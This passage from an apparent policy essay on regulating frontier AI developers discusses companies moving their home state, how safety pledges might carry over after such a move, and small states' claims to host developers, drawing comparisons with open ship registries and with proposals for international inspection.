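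Companies can have good reasons to change home states, such as access to capital, customers or talent, or bad treatment by their government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the last reason is plausible. A rule of continued responsibility could keep a company tied to a government it was trying to escape. The rule should therefore carry over only the safety duties in the old pledge, and end at once if the new state's pledge is at least as strict. A move like Langdock's, from an American parent to a German one, might then face no waiting period.

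**Small states' claim to host developers.** Small states could object that a test based on researchers and computers favours the countries that already have them, especially the United States and China. A state with low taxes and good courts might earn no points. Open ship registries gave countries such as the Marshall Islands income, and their governments may see no reason to treat AI differently.

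Under a factor test, a small state could still charge for registering a developer, but it could not offer to replace a strict pledge with a lenient one. A state that wanted to supervise developers properly might need help, because few small governments employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. Trager and colleagues proposed that the international organisation inspect companies at the home state's request, while that state kept the power to impose penalties. Joint responsibility could also help, because the old home state would share its inspectors' findings with the new one until it had inspectors of its own.
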